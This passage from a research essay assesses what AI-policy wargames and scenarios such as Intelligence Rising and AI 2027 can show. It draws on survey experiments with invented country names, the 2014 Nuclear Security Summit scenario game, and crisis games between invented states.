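In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reported that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" that competition will push companies to release unsafe technology. A game can't validate that if its designers built the competition in. Gruetzemacher and colleagues openly describe several of their rules, which can be compared with the patterns they report.

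| What the designers or facilitators put in | What the facilitators reported |
|---|---|
| Companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early | In most games companies move faster than governments can respond |
| An American attempt to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, which stand for opposition in Congress or the courts | Full nationalisation is easier for China |
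| The United States has an election every second turn, decided by dice and circumstances | Elections distract the United States and disrupt its strategy |
| After a treaty, the facilitator may privately ask each party whether it will comply or defect | Defections are common |

The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, to lead players to conclude that real progress might be faster than they had thought. Players who reached that conclusion were responding to the design.

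The assumptions may still be right. The United States holds elections, and companies have often moved faster than regulators. But the evidence for those claims comes from history and law, and 43 games add nothing to it. A lawyer who has studied the Defense Production Act is a better source on how hard it would be for Washington to take over an AI company than a facilitator who decided that a takeover required an extra dice roll.

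The games can provide evidence about what players do within the rules. The players' refusal to hold back a finished system is the best candidate for such evidence, since the rules allowed a delay and the facilitator pointed this out. But I think it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the players had victory conditions, the afternoon was nearly over, and a bad roll would have no consequences they cared about the next day.

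AI 2027 has the additional problem that its story and its exercise influence each other. Early exercises informed the story, the story supplies the starting point for later exercises, and the same team is responsible for both. Every run includes cyberattacks, which is unsurprising if a run begins with China holding a stolen copy of the best American model.

Changing the starting assumptions is a much better test than repeating the game. A player who tried two later variants reported very different results. In one, the American president was competent and very worried about AI, the world agreed to pause, and humanity won easily. In the other, China had those qualities and the United States didn't. The United States was ahead and unwilling to pause, China had too little to offer it, and the AIs won easily. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the outcome depends heavily on who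 is president, which the designers chose.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They warn that facilitators who also designed the game push its story in particular directions, and they would like other teams to build their own games so that people can compare the lessons. They add that the game is mainly for teaching. They have a stronger answer on the speed of AI progress, because the pace they had exaggerated for effect turned out to be surprisingly accurate. The AI Futures Project defends its starting point with reasons that a critic can dispute, such as the weak security of AI companies. That is a fair defence of the premise, but it means the argument has to be about the premise, which the runs can't settle.

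### When a detailed story seems likelier

People who have imagined an event tend to judge it more likely. John Carroll showed this in two experiments, published in 1978 as *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, and each group then tended to rate the victory it had imagined as more likely. A second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, gave similar results. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

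Imagining an event seems to make people think it more likely only when the event is easy to imagine. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues, people who imagined catching a disease with familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to get it. Those who imagined vague and unfamiliar symptoms thought it less likely. This matters for AI 2027 because much effort went into making its strange future easy to picture. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text in a more engaging style.

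Detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable. Suppose a scenario has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^6, or about 26%. A reader who finds every step plausible can easily conclude that the ending is plausible too.

Experts make the same mistake. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They gave too much probability to too many scenarios, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who were generally better forecasters, were the most susceptible, apparently because they could see how each scenario might come true. The people most willing to engage with an exercise may therefore be the most misled by it.

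Nobody has measured how large this effect is for AI 2027 or Intelligence Rising. The designers of Intelligence Rising want some of it, since CSER lists making transformative AI "feel more plausible" among the game's purposes. They could reasonably argue that people dismiss unfamiliar dangers too quickly, so a vivid experience brings their estimates closer to the truth. The events of 2026 give that argument some support. But imagining a future makes it feel more likely whether or not it is, so a change in players' beliefs can't show that the new beliefs are more accurate.

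Kokotajlo and colleagues defend their scenario differently. They say that claims about the future are usually too vague to check, and that a concrete story lets people see later who was right. They offer to bet against critics and to pay $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, and they have graded their own predictions. They also say that writing out a whole story makes them notice things they had missed. Lawfare, in an interview with Kokotajlo about AI 2040, calls this "scenario scrutiny", testing a policy by describing in detail how it would work. When the team wrote out its own plan, it realised that a crash programme to develop verification technology would have to start earlier, and it changed its priorities. People can accept that lesson without believing that the story will happen.

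Alternative scenarios are a limited remedy for inflated probabilities, because Tetlock's experts became overconfident about several futures at once. Tetlock found that making people reconcile their estimates, so that the probabilities add up to 100%, helped to lower them. An organiser could do this easily at the end of an exercise by asking players to divide 100 points among a treaty, a war, a loss of control and everything else, then comparing their answers with those they gave before the exercise.

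## Experiments that replace real names with invented ones

RAND did not compare its invented European developer with a real company. Political scientists have compared real and invented names, but for countries and politicians rather than AI companies. In their survey experiments, each person reads one randomly assigned version of a short scenario, called a vignette, and researchers compare the answers across versions. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in the answers can be attributed to the wording.

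### One scenario, seven names

Jacklyn Majnemer and Gustav Meibauer ran the most direct test in *Names from Nowhere?* (2023). They showed 1,613 British adults a vignette about a country close to getting nuclear weapons and asked them to rate their approval of a strike on it from 1 to 7. Only the country's name changed between versions. Two names were real, four were invented, and one version said only "the country".

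| Name in the vignette | Average approval of a strike | Gap from Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2.32 | −1.25 |
| Iran | 3.57 | 0 |
| Kerejistan | 3.79 | +0.22 |
| "The country" | 3.89 | +0.32 |
| Minalo | 3.99 | +0.42 |
| Drakhar | 4.09 | +0.52 |
| Celesta | 4.10 | +0.53 |

Approval was higher for striking each of the four invented countries, and the nameless one, than for striking Iran. This greater readiness to approve force against an invented country than against a comparable real one is the fictionalization effect. Researchers usually invent a country to keep people's feelings about real countries out of their answers. If that had worked here, approval for striking the invented countries should have fallen somewhere between approval for striking an ally and approval for striking an adversary, where the midpoint is 2.95.

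The effect is modest. The largest gap, between Iran and Celesta, is about half a point, or 0.28 of a standard deviation. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, the typical person who read about Celesta was as willing to strike as someone at the 61st percentile of those who read about Iran. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 230 people, and two groups with identical views would differ by chance by 0.2 points or more about a quarter of the time, and by 0.35 or more about one time in twenty. By that rough standard, neither Kerejistan nor "the country" is clearly different from Iran, nor are the invented names clearly different from each other.

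The sound of the names seems to matter little. Drakhar sounds menacing and Celesta sounds gentle, yet their averages are almost identical, and the version with no name also scored above Iran. Missing knowledge is a better explanation for the gap with Iran. British adults can think of many reasons not to attack Iran, including the war in Iraq, the price of oil, the likely retaliation and the millions of people who live there. All they know about Celesta is that it is about to have a bomb. The averages fit this explanation but can't prove it, since people may also take an invented war less seriously.

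Real names aren't a neutral benchmark either. The gap between Canada and Iran is more than twice the gap between Iran and any invented country, so the choice of real country affected the answers more than the choice between real and invented. Iran was also the only real adversary in the set, and North Korea might have produced different results. The meaning of a real name also changes over time. The United States has since gone to war with Iran, so the same survey today could produce a different figure for Iran and the same one for Minalo.

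### Levels and differences

Brutger and colleagues tested their three kinds of abstraction by repeating three well-known experiments, each with more than 4,000 people. They confirmed the original findings, then checked whether abstraction made them stronger or weaker.

| Experiment | Finding they confirmed | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration policy (4,039 people) | People oppose a policy more if a politician from the other party endorses it | The endorser: Donald Trump or Joe Biden, a little-known senator, or an invented "Stephen Smith" |
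| Trade deal (4,491 people) | Americans prefer deals in which the United States gains more than the other country | No added context, irrelevant context, or context that bears on the decision |
| Nuclear strike (4,462 people) | People are readier to use nuclear weapons when these are much more likely to succeed than conventional ones | The target: Syria, Bolivia, an invented "Malaguay", or "a foreign country"; also a long or short text |

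Calling the scenario hypothetical did not meaningfully change any of the three findings. This is good news for facilitators, who can hardly avoid doing so, but only the immigration experiment included a version that the researchers presented as real. The other two compared a text explicitly labeled hypothetical with one that only implied it.

Added context weakened the effects but never reversed them. Irrelevant padding did little, and the clear reduction in the trade experiment came from context that bore on the decision. Brutger and colleagues found that people who read the longer texts were worse at remembering the key fact in the experiment, which they think explains the weaker effects. Sarah Kreps and Stephen Roblin also found stronger effects in short texts but explain them differently. In *Survey Format and the Trade-Off Between Internal and External Validity*, they gave 1,400 people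 a scenario about a country developing nuclear weapons, as a short vignette, a long one or a mock news story. People remembered whether the country was a democracy about equally well in all three formats. But those who read the short vignette about an autocracy were the least likely to think its people were mostly white and Christian, so some of their greater willingness to attack may have come from what they imagined about the population.

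The two explanations have different consequences for an AI exercise. Suppose players react strongly to a short scenario in which a developer took nine days to notice an intrusion. If they do so because the delay is easy to remember, a fuller scenario will weaken their reaction, as a real crisis would, and the organisers only have to allow for the short scenario exaggerating it. If they are filling gaps in the scenario, they are reacting partly to a company they have imagined, and the organisers don't know what they imagined.

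Names mattered only when they were famous. Syria, Bolivia, Malaguay and "a foreign country" produced similar effects in the nuclear experiment, and the little-known senators had about as much influence as the fictional Stephen Smith. An endorsement by Trump or Biden influenced people more. Brutger and colleagues suggest that people have firm beliefs about a famous politician, so they learn more about the policy from the endorsement. By the same reasoning, a famous name should reduce the effect when people are judging the famous actor itself, because firm beliefs are harder to change. Brutger and colleagues didn't test that prediction, though they cite other work that agrees with it. *Abstraction in Experimental Design*, a later book by Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), reached the same three conclusions from a wider range of experiments.

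These results seem to contradict the British ones because the two teams measured different things. Majnemer and Meibauer compared how much people approved of a strike, while Brutger and colleagues compared how much approval changed when a fact in the scenario changed. If calling the target Malaguay raises approval by half a point whether or not nuclear weapons are more effective in the scenario, the difference in approval between those two versions stays the same and the invented name appears harmless.

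In exercises, the level of approval is usually what matters. RAND reported that players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted to shut down the dangerous machines. Every run had the same number of deaths, so RAND could not report how much players' willingness changed as deaths increased. The reassuring finding about invented names therefore applies to a comparison that AI exercises rarely make, such as running the same invented crisis with and without a reporting law and looking only at the difference in results.

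### How much one word conveys

Changing a single word in a scenario can change much of what readers believe about it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, show this with the word "democracy". In July 2015 they surveyed 3,080 Americans about a country six months from its first nuclear bomb. They told half the respondents that it was a democracy and the other half that it wasn't, then asked all of them whether they would support using force. Such an experiment is meant to test whether people are reluctant to attack democracies because they are democracies.

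That requires information equivalence. Let Z be 1 if person i reads that the country is a democracy and 0 if person i reads that it isn't, and let B be everything else that person believes about the country. The condition is

B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every person i.

To isolate the effect of democracy, the label must not change respondents' other beliefs about the country. To check this, Dafoe and colleagues asked about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. Respondents had to describe the country as it was ten years earlier, so that they wouldn't treat these features as results of its political system. In the basic version, the label changed the answers on all ten. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, whiter and more Christian country that was more likely to be an American ally. Any reluctance to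 attack it might have come from those beliefs rather than from its political system.

These readers had good reason to assume that a country described as a democracy was also richer and friendlier to the United States, since real democracies tend to be. That is why a common remedy failed when Dafoe and colleagues tried it. They told some people that the situation was general and not about any specific country in the news, but those people's background beliefs shifted just as much.

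A second remedy, stating the background facts, worked better, but only for the facts stated. When the text specified the country's trade and alliances, the label had less effect on beliefs about those, though still some, and it continued to affect beliefs about religion and oil. The most effective remedy was to make the key fact look like an accident. Participants read that an officer had shot the president of a fragile democracy. Some read that the bullet hit the president's head and the army took power, others that it hit the shoulder and democracy survived. Where the bullet hit gives readers almost no information about oil reserves, so the two groups' background beliefs differed much less.

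In another experiment, a company gave out nursery places to its employees by lottery, and winning or losing still changed what people believed about the company. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that winners assumed there were many places and losers assumed the lottery was a publicity stunt.

Violations of information equivalence don't always invalidate the conclusion. In the nuclear experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy in every version, and the estimated effect was slightly larger in the assassination version than in the others. But nobody could have known that without running the better version.

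The same problem would affect an exercise designed to find out how much a slow response matters. Officials who are told that Merrow Labs took nine days to notice the intrusion will reasonably assume that it is also understaffed, careless with passwords and perhaps not telling the whole truth. Their anger then has several causes, and a recommendation that every developer should report within a day addresses only one. A designer could write that a storm had cut the connection to the monitoring centre, which would make the delay weaker evidence of the company's other failings. But the case would then be less typical, since storms don't cause most slow responses.

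### Picturing a real country anyway

Some readers also think of a real country when a scenario leaves the country unnamed. Suong, Desposato and Gartzke (2023), in *Thinking Generically and Specifically in International Relations Survey Experiments*, asked people in Brazil, China, Japan, Sweden and Ukraine about the use of force against an unnamed country and encouraged them to think of it in the abstract. About 20% thought of a specific country anyway.

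On average, people who pictured a country reacted to the scenario's facts much as the others did, even if the country was an implausible one. But the main effect could change when the imagined country contradicted the text, for example when someone read about a dictatorship while picturing a democracy.

A minority of people who picture a specific real case may have little effect on an average over thousands, but they can matter more in a group of twelve. If each player independently has a one in five chance of picturing such a case, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93%, and the expected number is 2.4. Any of them may be the person who talks most. The share is probably higher than a fifth for AI scenarios, because only a handful of companies are building the most advanced models, whereas there are nearly 200 countries.

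### From countries to AI companies

No published experiment seems to have presented people with the same AI incident involving a real developer and an invented one. Recent surveys about AI tend to use only generic actors. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to choose between regulations drawn up by "government authorities" or "technology firms". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked respondents to imagine working at an unnamed tech company that had built a conscious AI. Neither included a version with a real name for comparison.

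The closest research is about the nationality of AI models. In a poll by the research firm Public First, which The Next Web reported in June 2026, people trusted models from their own country most, and 19% of non-Americans said they did not trust an American one. But a label doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people changed their minds about as much after talking to a supposedly Chinese chatbot as after talking to a supposedly American one. Cheng (2026) describes an experiment closer to what AI exercises need, which gives the same model one of three labels: the respondent's own country, a rival power, or an international open-source project. Cheng's summary does not include the results.

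Other researchers have run similar tests on AI models. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated texts whose author labels were true, false or missing. Claude's text scored about 60% under its own name and 18% when labelled as Gemini's. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), replacing country names with colours, as some influential wargames have done, left most models about as consistent in their decisions as before, though the decisions themselves could still have changed. Neither result is strong evidence about people, but the first is a reason for caution about using AI models in place of human players.

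So any conclusion about invented AI companies has to be drawn by analogy from countries. The analogy suggests that players will be somewhat readier to shut down Merrow Labs than a real company in the same position, because Merrow has no customers or staff to protect, just as Celesta has no cities. But the direction is less certain than it was for countries. Some officials may dislike a particular real company so much that they would treat an invented one more gently, and the Canada result shows how strongly a friendly reputation can have the opposite effect. A scenario about Mistral and one about a Chinese developer might differ from each other more than either would from one about Merrow.

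Invented names also carry associations. In *The Perception of Names in Experimental Studies on Ethnic Origin*, van Oosten (2026) warns that personal names convey more than the ethnic background researchers use them to signal, and may convey different things in different countries. She recommends testing names on people first. The same applies to company names. "OpenBrain" resembles OpenAI, "FlowGPT" shares "GPT" with ChatGPT, and Merrow is a suburb of Guildford, which may lead a British player to picture a small English firm. An organiser could test the name Merrow Labs by asking a few dozen people where they think the company is based, how large it is and who funds it. Asking players the same questions privately after an exercise would show whether they had been picturing the same company.

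Playing a fictional scenario may itself weaken participants' understanding of the law. According to *Breaking Bad*, a study of surveys that use fictional war crimes, asking Americans whether they would approve of such acts made them worse at identifying what the law requires in war. If exercises work in a similar way, officials who order the seizure of a fictional company's computers could come away with a poorer understanding of whether they are allowed to do so. Organisers can guard against this by having a lawyer explain the officials' real powers before the session ends.

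### Members of the public, answering alone

Almost all of this evidence comes from members of the public who read a few paragraphs on a screen and chose an answer. They were giving an opinion about a strike, which is easier than ordering one, and they didn't have to argue with colleagues, defend a department or advise a minister. None of these experiments measured whether officials respond differently from the public, or whether invented names make people more candid.

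Some of these differences probably make real names more important in an exercise than in a survey. Brutger and colleagues found that names matter when people know a lot about the people or organizations named, and an official who regulates AI knows far more about OpenAI than most voters do. Discussion could weaken or strengthen the effect of an invented name. A colleague may point out that Merrow Labs must have customers, restoring some of the missing reasons for restraint. Or the group may accept the first person's picture of the company and build on it.

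Researchers would also be unlikely to detect an effect as small as the British one in ordinary exercises. They need about 200 independent answers for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. If each exercise produces one group decision, that means around 400 exercises, and RAND had run 52 across all nine of its scenarios. Organisers could instead collect an answer from each player before the discussion starts. Every player would privately read the opening incident, half of them with a real company and half with an invented one, and write down what they would recommend. With about twelve players a session, 52 sessions would have produced some 600 answers from the kind of people whose decisions the exercises are about.

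## The 2014 Nuclear Security Summit game and the case for candour

The survey experiments left open whether invented names make people franker. In March 2014, at The Hague, leaders from more than 50 countries played through a nuclear terrorism scenario that began in an invented country. This game was closer to the AI exercises than the surveys were.

They had come for the third Nuclear Security Summit, chaired by the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. Barack Obama had started the series, which ran to four meetings between 2010 and 2016, to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. According to *2014*, a page on the organisers' Nuclear Security Summit website, 53 countries, four international organisations and 58 leaders took part.

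### Four videos and a touch screen

Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, Obama's adviser on weapons of mass destruction, gave the fullest account of the game in NBC News' *When War Games Meets a Model UN* (2014). The leaders watched four three-minute videos. In the first, a mock intelligence chief told them that a terrorist network wanted to attack the international financial system with a nuclear device. In the second and third, they learned that the network had stolen radioactive material from a country that guarded it badly. Reuters' *World leaders play nuclear wargame at summit in The Hague* (2014) names the country as Brinia. The thieves could use the stolen material in a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but it was not highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon.

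After the videos, the leaders answered multiple-choice questions on touch screens about what they would do at home and how they would work with other countries. They then saw the group's anonymous answers and discussed them. In the last video, the terrorists failed to build their bomb.

*War games in The Hague* (McDonald-Gibson, 2014) quotes a British official as saying that the leaders "took the right decisions to ensure a happy ending". But Sherwood-Randall said that any of the answers could be correct, depending on a country's size and history, so it is hard to see what a wrong decision would have been. No account mentions a second version of the last video. The organisers had probably fixed the ending in advance. If so, this was a tabletop exercise, although the press called it a war game, and the outcome is not evidence of how well the leaders chose.

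### What the organisers wanted from it

Rutte wanted to make the summit more interactive, and told reporters that scenarios allow discussions "which are as real as possible". Sherwood-Randall said the Americans wanted the game to get more governments to hold drills and keep better inventories of their nuclear and radiological material, including the radioactive sources that hospitals use. According to the NZ Herald, American officials wanted a "scare you to death" shock. The White House's *Press Gaggle by Senior Administration Officials en route Brussels, Belgium* (2014) quotes another official explaining that the session reinforced the need to secure the materials, which was the main subject of the summit. The game was therefore largely an attempt to persuade leaders of something its planners already believed.

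Two officials credited the session's format with encouraging open discussion, but neither said that inventing Brinia would make anyone speak more freely. Fox News' *Obama reportedly plays nuclear war game with world leaders at summit* (2014) reports that a summit spokesman told the Telegraph the aim was discussion and problem solving without leaders reading out written statements. The British official said the session encouraged leaders to share "their own thoughts and experiences".

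The invented country, Brinia, also had a simpler diplomatic use, which was to avoid embarrassing a real one. In *Securing the 2014 Summit* (Davenport and Horner, 2013), Piet de Klerk, the lead Dutch negotiator, said that most countries with nuclear material were taking part in the summits. If the organisers had given Brinia's role to a real country, its leader would probably have been in the room while its stockpile was described as badly guarded.

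The Telegraph reported that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, thought a game was inappropriate at such a meeting and that Obama, who had helped to plan it, overrode her. The spokesman said leaders had doubts about taking part without their expert civil servants but were more enthusiastic by the end. Merkel afterwards called it "a new, helpful experience". According to the German government's summary, *For greater nuclear security*, she also considered practising the response to an attack as important as identifying all sources of nuclear material. She may have changed her mind, but she would have had good reason to praise Obama's idea in public even if she had not.

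### Looking for its effects

*The Hague Nuclear Security Summit Communiqué* (Council of the European Union, 2014), the leaders' joint statement, does not mention the game. Two passages are close to the game's lessons. One supports stronger protection for radioactive sources, and the other reaffirms the need for emergency preparedness but does not commit anyone to hold drills.

Neither passage is likely to have come from the game, because officials had been preparing the summit's commitments since November 2012. In October 2013, five months before the leaders saw Brinia, de Klerk described a draft noting that considerably more states had adopted the international guidance on radioactive sources. The final communiqué makes nearly the same point in similar words. At his opening press conference, Rutte said the ball was already on the penalty spot and the leaders only had to kick it in (Open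 Nieuwsbank, *Persconferentie Rutte voorafgaand aan de Nuclear Security Summit 2014*, 2014).

Attendees whose views appear in CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* said the most substantive promises at these summits came from "gift baskets", voluntary pledges by groups of countries. The most prominent in 2014 was a pledge by 35 countries to follow the recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. De Klerk was also recruiting countries for that pledge in October 2013.

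The game's format had a clearer influence. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary, took part in the Hague game, and the National Nuclear Security Administration's *DNN Sentinel* (2016) credits it with motivating him to host a similar exercise, Apex Gold, in January 2016. Ministers and other senior representatives from 37 countries met at a nuclear weapons laboratory in California and worked through a scenario in which highly enriched uranium was lost. World leaders played another scenario at the 2016 summit. In the White House's *Remarks by President Obama and Prime Minister Rutte at Opening Session* (2016), Rutte called the Hague discussion a "valuable experience" and said the leaders were using the tool again.

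It is harder to say whether governments held more drills of their own. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Highlights National Progress Reports* (2016) lists a joint exercise that Argentina and Chile had run on a crime involving radiation. They ran it through an international partnership that was active before the Hague summit, and nothing connects the exercise to Brinia.

Amandeep Singh Gill, a diplomat who led India's preparations for the summits, gives the game more credit. In *The 2014 Nuclear Security Summit at The Hague*, Gill (2020) writes that the scenario strengthened leaders' emotional connection with the issue, and that this helped whole governments learn. He worked on the process for years, so his judgement is informed, but it concerns interest in the subject. A leader can become deeply interested in nuclear terrorism without admitting anything about the hospitals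 at home.

At the 2016 session, Obama asked the press to leave before the video began (Obama, 2016, *Remarks at the Closing Session of the Nuclear Security Summit*). China's president, Xi Jinping, then responded with a four-point proposal based on "China's practice and experience", covering control of materials, terrorism online, emergency response and better laws. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the proposal the next day in *Xi Jinping Attends Scenario-Based Policy Discussion and Closing Session* (2016). Xi's response looks very much like a prepared speech, even though he was discussing a simulated crisis behind closed doors.

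### Asking about other people

The best evidence that indirectness makes people more candid comes from surveys. People who would be embarrassed to answer honestly about themselves may give an honest answer when a researcher asks what others think or do. Fisher's *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (1993) compared direct and indirect questions in three studies. Indirect questions reduced social desirability bias on topics where people cared about social approval and made no significant difference on neutral ones. The usual explanation, which the American Marketing Association's *Proven and new survey techniques to obtain sensitive information from consumers* repeats, is that people project their own beliefs onto others.

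An American survey about farm animals shows how large the gap between direct and indirect answers can be, and why it is hard to interpret. In Faunalytics' *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning*, 15.6% of people said low meat prices mattered more to them than the animals' well-being, but 67.5% said the average American felt that way. Faunalytics attributes the gap to social desirability bias. But someone who cares about animals can sincerely believe that most people don't. If 51% of Americans put prices first and everyone knew it, everyone should say that the average American does, and the indirect figure would be 100%. We therefore can't read the 67.5% as the true share of people who put prices first.

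The same ambiguity affects Brinia, because a leader who says that its hospitals have probably lost track of their radioactive sources may be admitting to a problem at home or thinking of a neighbour.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, estimated the bias another way, by pooling three decades of "list experiments". In a list experiment, half the respondents see a few harmless statements and say only how many apply to them. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group averages 1.4 and the second 1.6, about 20% of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed which statements they counted. If only 12% admit to it when asked directly, the bias is eight percentage points. They found that the bias was typically smaller than ten points and in some areas about zero.

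That is less than the argument for fictional scenarios seems to assume, though most of these respondents were ordinary people answering a stranger. An official criticising an ally in front of colleagues has more to lose. *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviewed the survey evidence and concluded that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, because people edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer or trouble from third parties. An exercise with the official's superior at the table could well produce a much larger bias than a questionnaire.

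### Fiction and the other protections

Blair, Coppock and Moor argue that people distort their answers when they have in mind someone whose opinion matters to them, think that person could learn their answer, think that person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. Organisers can weaken any of these four conditions, and at The Hague they weakened several at once.

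| Protection | How it might make people franker | At The Hague |
|---|---|---|
| Invented country | Criticism has no real target, so it costs less | Brinia |
| Non-attribution | Nobody can learn who gave an answer | Applied to the touch-screen answers but not to the discussion |
| Closed doors | Fewer people hear | Reporters depended on officials' accounts |
| No advisers or written statements | Speakers can't fall back on an official position | Only partly, since Sherwood-Randall was at Obama's side |
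| No superiors | Nobody present can punish the speaker | Automatic, since heads of government have none |

Only the first of these requires fiction. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, ran a discussion of the same subject a year earlier under rules that appear in its *3rd Global Dialogue Rapporteurs Report* (2013). Participants spoke for themselves and not their governments, and nobody was to cite individuals in any other context. The Hague summit also had an informal session, for heads of delegation only, on the future of the summits. If leaders were unusually open during the game, they may have been just as open in that session, which involved no invented country.

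The protections also didn't keep the discussion fully private. Sherwood-Randall told NBC that Obama had said in the discussion that drills helped Boston's emergency services respond to the 2013 marathon bombing. This remark reflects well on his own government, and officials may have passed on only the flattering remarks, so we can't tell from the press reports whether anyone was frank.

AI exercises can combine protections in the same way. If an exercise uses an invented developer and also promises non-attribution, nobody can tell which of the two made officials speak freely. This matters because non-attribution is easy to arrange and doesn't change the facts of the case, as an invented developer does.

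### Frank answers may be worse predictions

Even if fiction makes officials franker, one objection to relying on what they say is that statements about Brinia commit nobody. A leader who publicly promises to close a border faces consequences for leaving it open, so the promise is some evidence of what will happen. Breaking the same promise in a game has no such consequences, so the promise doesn't provide that evidence.

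Suppose a minister's real decision is a mixture of a private view and the position that the minister's office, allies and lawyers press for:

d = a·v + (1 − a)·p

Here v is the private view, p is the official position, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight the private view carries. If the minister's willingness to close a border, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 80 in the private view and 30 in the official position, and a is 0.3, the real decision comes out at 45. The frank answer is then wrong by 35 points and the guarded one by 15. The frank answer is the better guide only when a is above one half, and in a crisis involving many governments a may well be lower.

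A fictional setting can also change v itself. People approve force more readily against invented countries than against some real ones, so they may answer more harshly about Brinia because the question is different, not because they are being more honest.

The objection is much weaker when applied to a diagnosis, because someone can check it. Suppose a health minister admits during a game that nobody has a complete list of the country's hospital radiation sources. The admission doesn't have to bind anyone to be useful, as long as it is candid enough for an organiser to learn where to look.

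### How to measure candour

The evidence about candour at The Hague, and in the AI exercises from RAND and Intelligence Rising, is testimony from people who attended or ran the events. Nobody reported comparing what players said with what they would have said under real names, or with the truth.

Organisers would need to check officials' answers against the truth, because a difference between two sets of answers doesn't show which is more honest. They would therefore need questions with verifiable answers, such as whether a ministry could list its high-activity radioactive sources within a day. They could randomly assign each official a real or an invented country and, separately, tell them that their answers would be named or anonymous. This would separate the effect of fiction from that of anonymity. The measure of candour would be the share of officials who admitted that their ministry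 couldn't produce the list, among those whose ministries couldn't. A further round could test the effect of having a superior in the room.

Organisers would need about 350 such officials on each side of a comparison, or 700 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in admissions from 30% to 40%. The same 700 could test both fiction and anonymity, because half of them would receive each. The 58 leaders at The Hague would have been far too few. If half of them had played with a real country, organisers would probably have detected only a difference of roughly 37 percentage points or more.

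Officials might also guard their answers if they knew an inspection would follow. Organisers could avoid that by using reviews inspectors have already completed. By the time of the Hague summit, the IAEA had sent 62 missions to 40 countries to examine how they protected their nuclear material.

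## Crisis games between invented states

Most AI exercises run only a few times, so it is hard to tell whether a group's decisions came from the crisis or from the people in the room. Two American research teams designed crises they could repeat a hundred times or more. Both teams invented the countries, gave a new weapon to only some players, and looked at whether having it made nuclear war more likely.

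### Our State and Other State

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes Jacquelyn Schneider's International Crisis Wargame, a series with 580 players about a dispute between two equally matched nuclear powers called Our State and Other State. Four to six players act as the cabinet of Our State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in Our State's Gray Region and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. For each scenario, the team writes a response plan, choosing from sixteen actions and explaining its aims. The players included students, naval officers, Silicon Valley technologists, nuclear weapons specialists and at least one former head of state.

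The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a way to break into Other State's nuclear command network and block its launches. Others had a vulnerability, which meant Other State could do the same to them. The remaining teams had both or neither.

Teams had no live opponent, and nothing they did in the first scenario changed the second. Schneider's own definition of a wargame requires players' choices to have consequences, so the study was closer to a tabletop exercise run as an experiment. But every team faced the same crisis, so the researchers could compare their plans directly.

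| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

All of the roughly ten teams that used nuclear weapons had the exploit, although many scholars had expected vulnerable states to strike early for fear of losing the ability to strike at all. If the exploit made no difference and the four groups were equal in size, a split that lopsided would occur less than once in 500 tries. The gap in nuclear alerts is much weaker evidence, since groups of this size would differ that much by chance about one time in five.

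Vulnerability to hacking mostly made teams more cautious, and some players explained that they doubted their own weapons would work. But many vulnerable teams also gave junior commanders authority to launch or proposed automatic retaliation, so that hackers could not prevent a response. Both measures make accidental nuclear war more likely.

Schneider and colleagues made the exploit stronger than they thought likely in reality. This was sensible because earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour, and finding no effect from even an extreme exploit would have been convincing. But the exploit did have an effect, and the design can't show whether a more realistic one would.

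The games used invented states partly to reassure current and former officials that they weren't revealing secrets about their own countries, and partly to study how people behave across many possible crises without any one real conflict shaping their answers. When players were asked afterwards whether they had thought of a particular country, 59% said yes, about three times the share in the survey experiments on unnamed countries. The question may have inflated the figure, because it mentioned that players often do this. Players named places as different as Crimea, Kuwait and North Korea, with no pattern from one session to the next, so no single conflict skewed the results. But members of the same cabinet may each have had a different country in mind.

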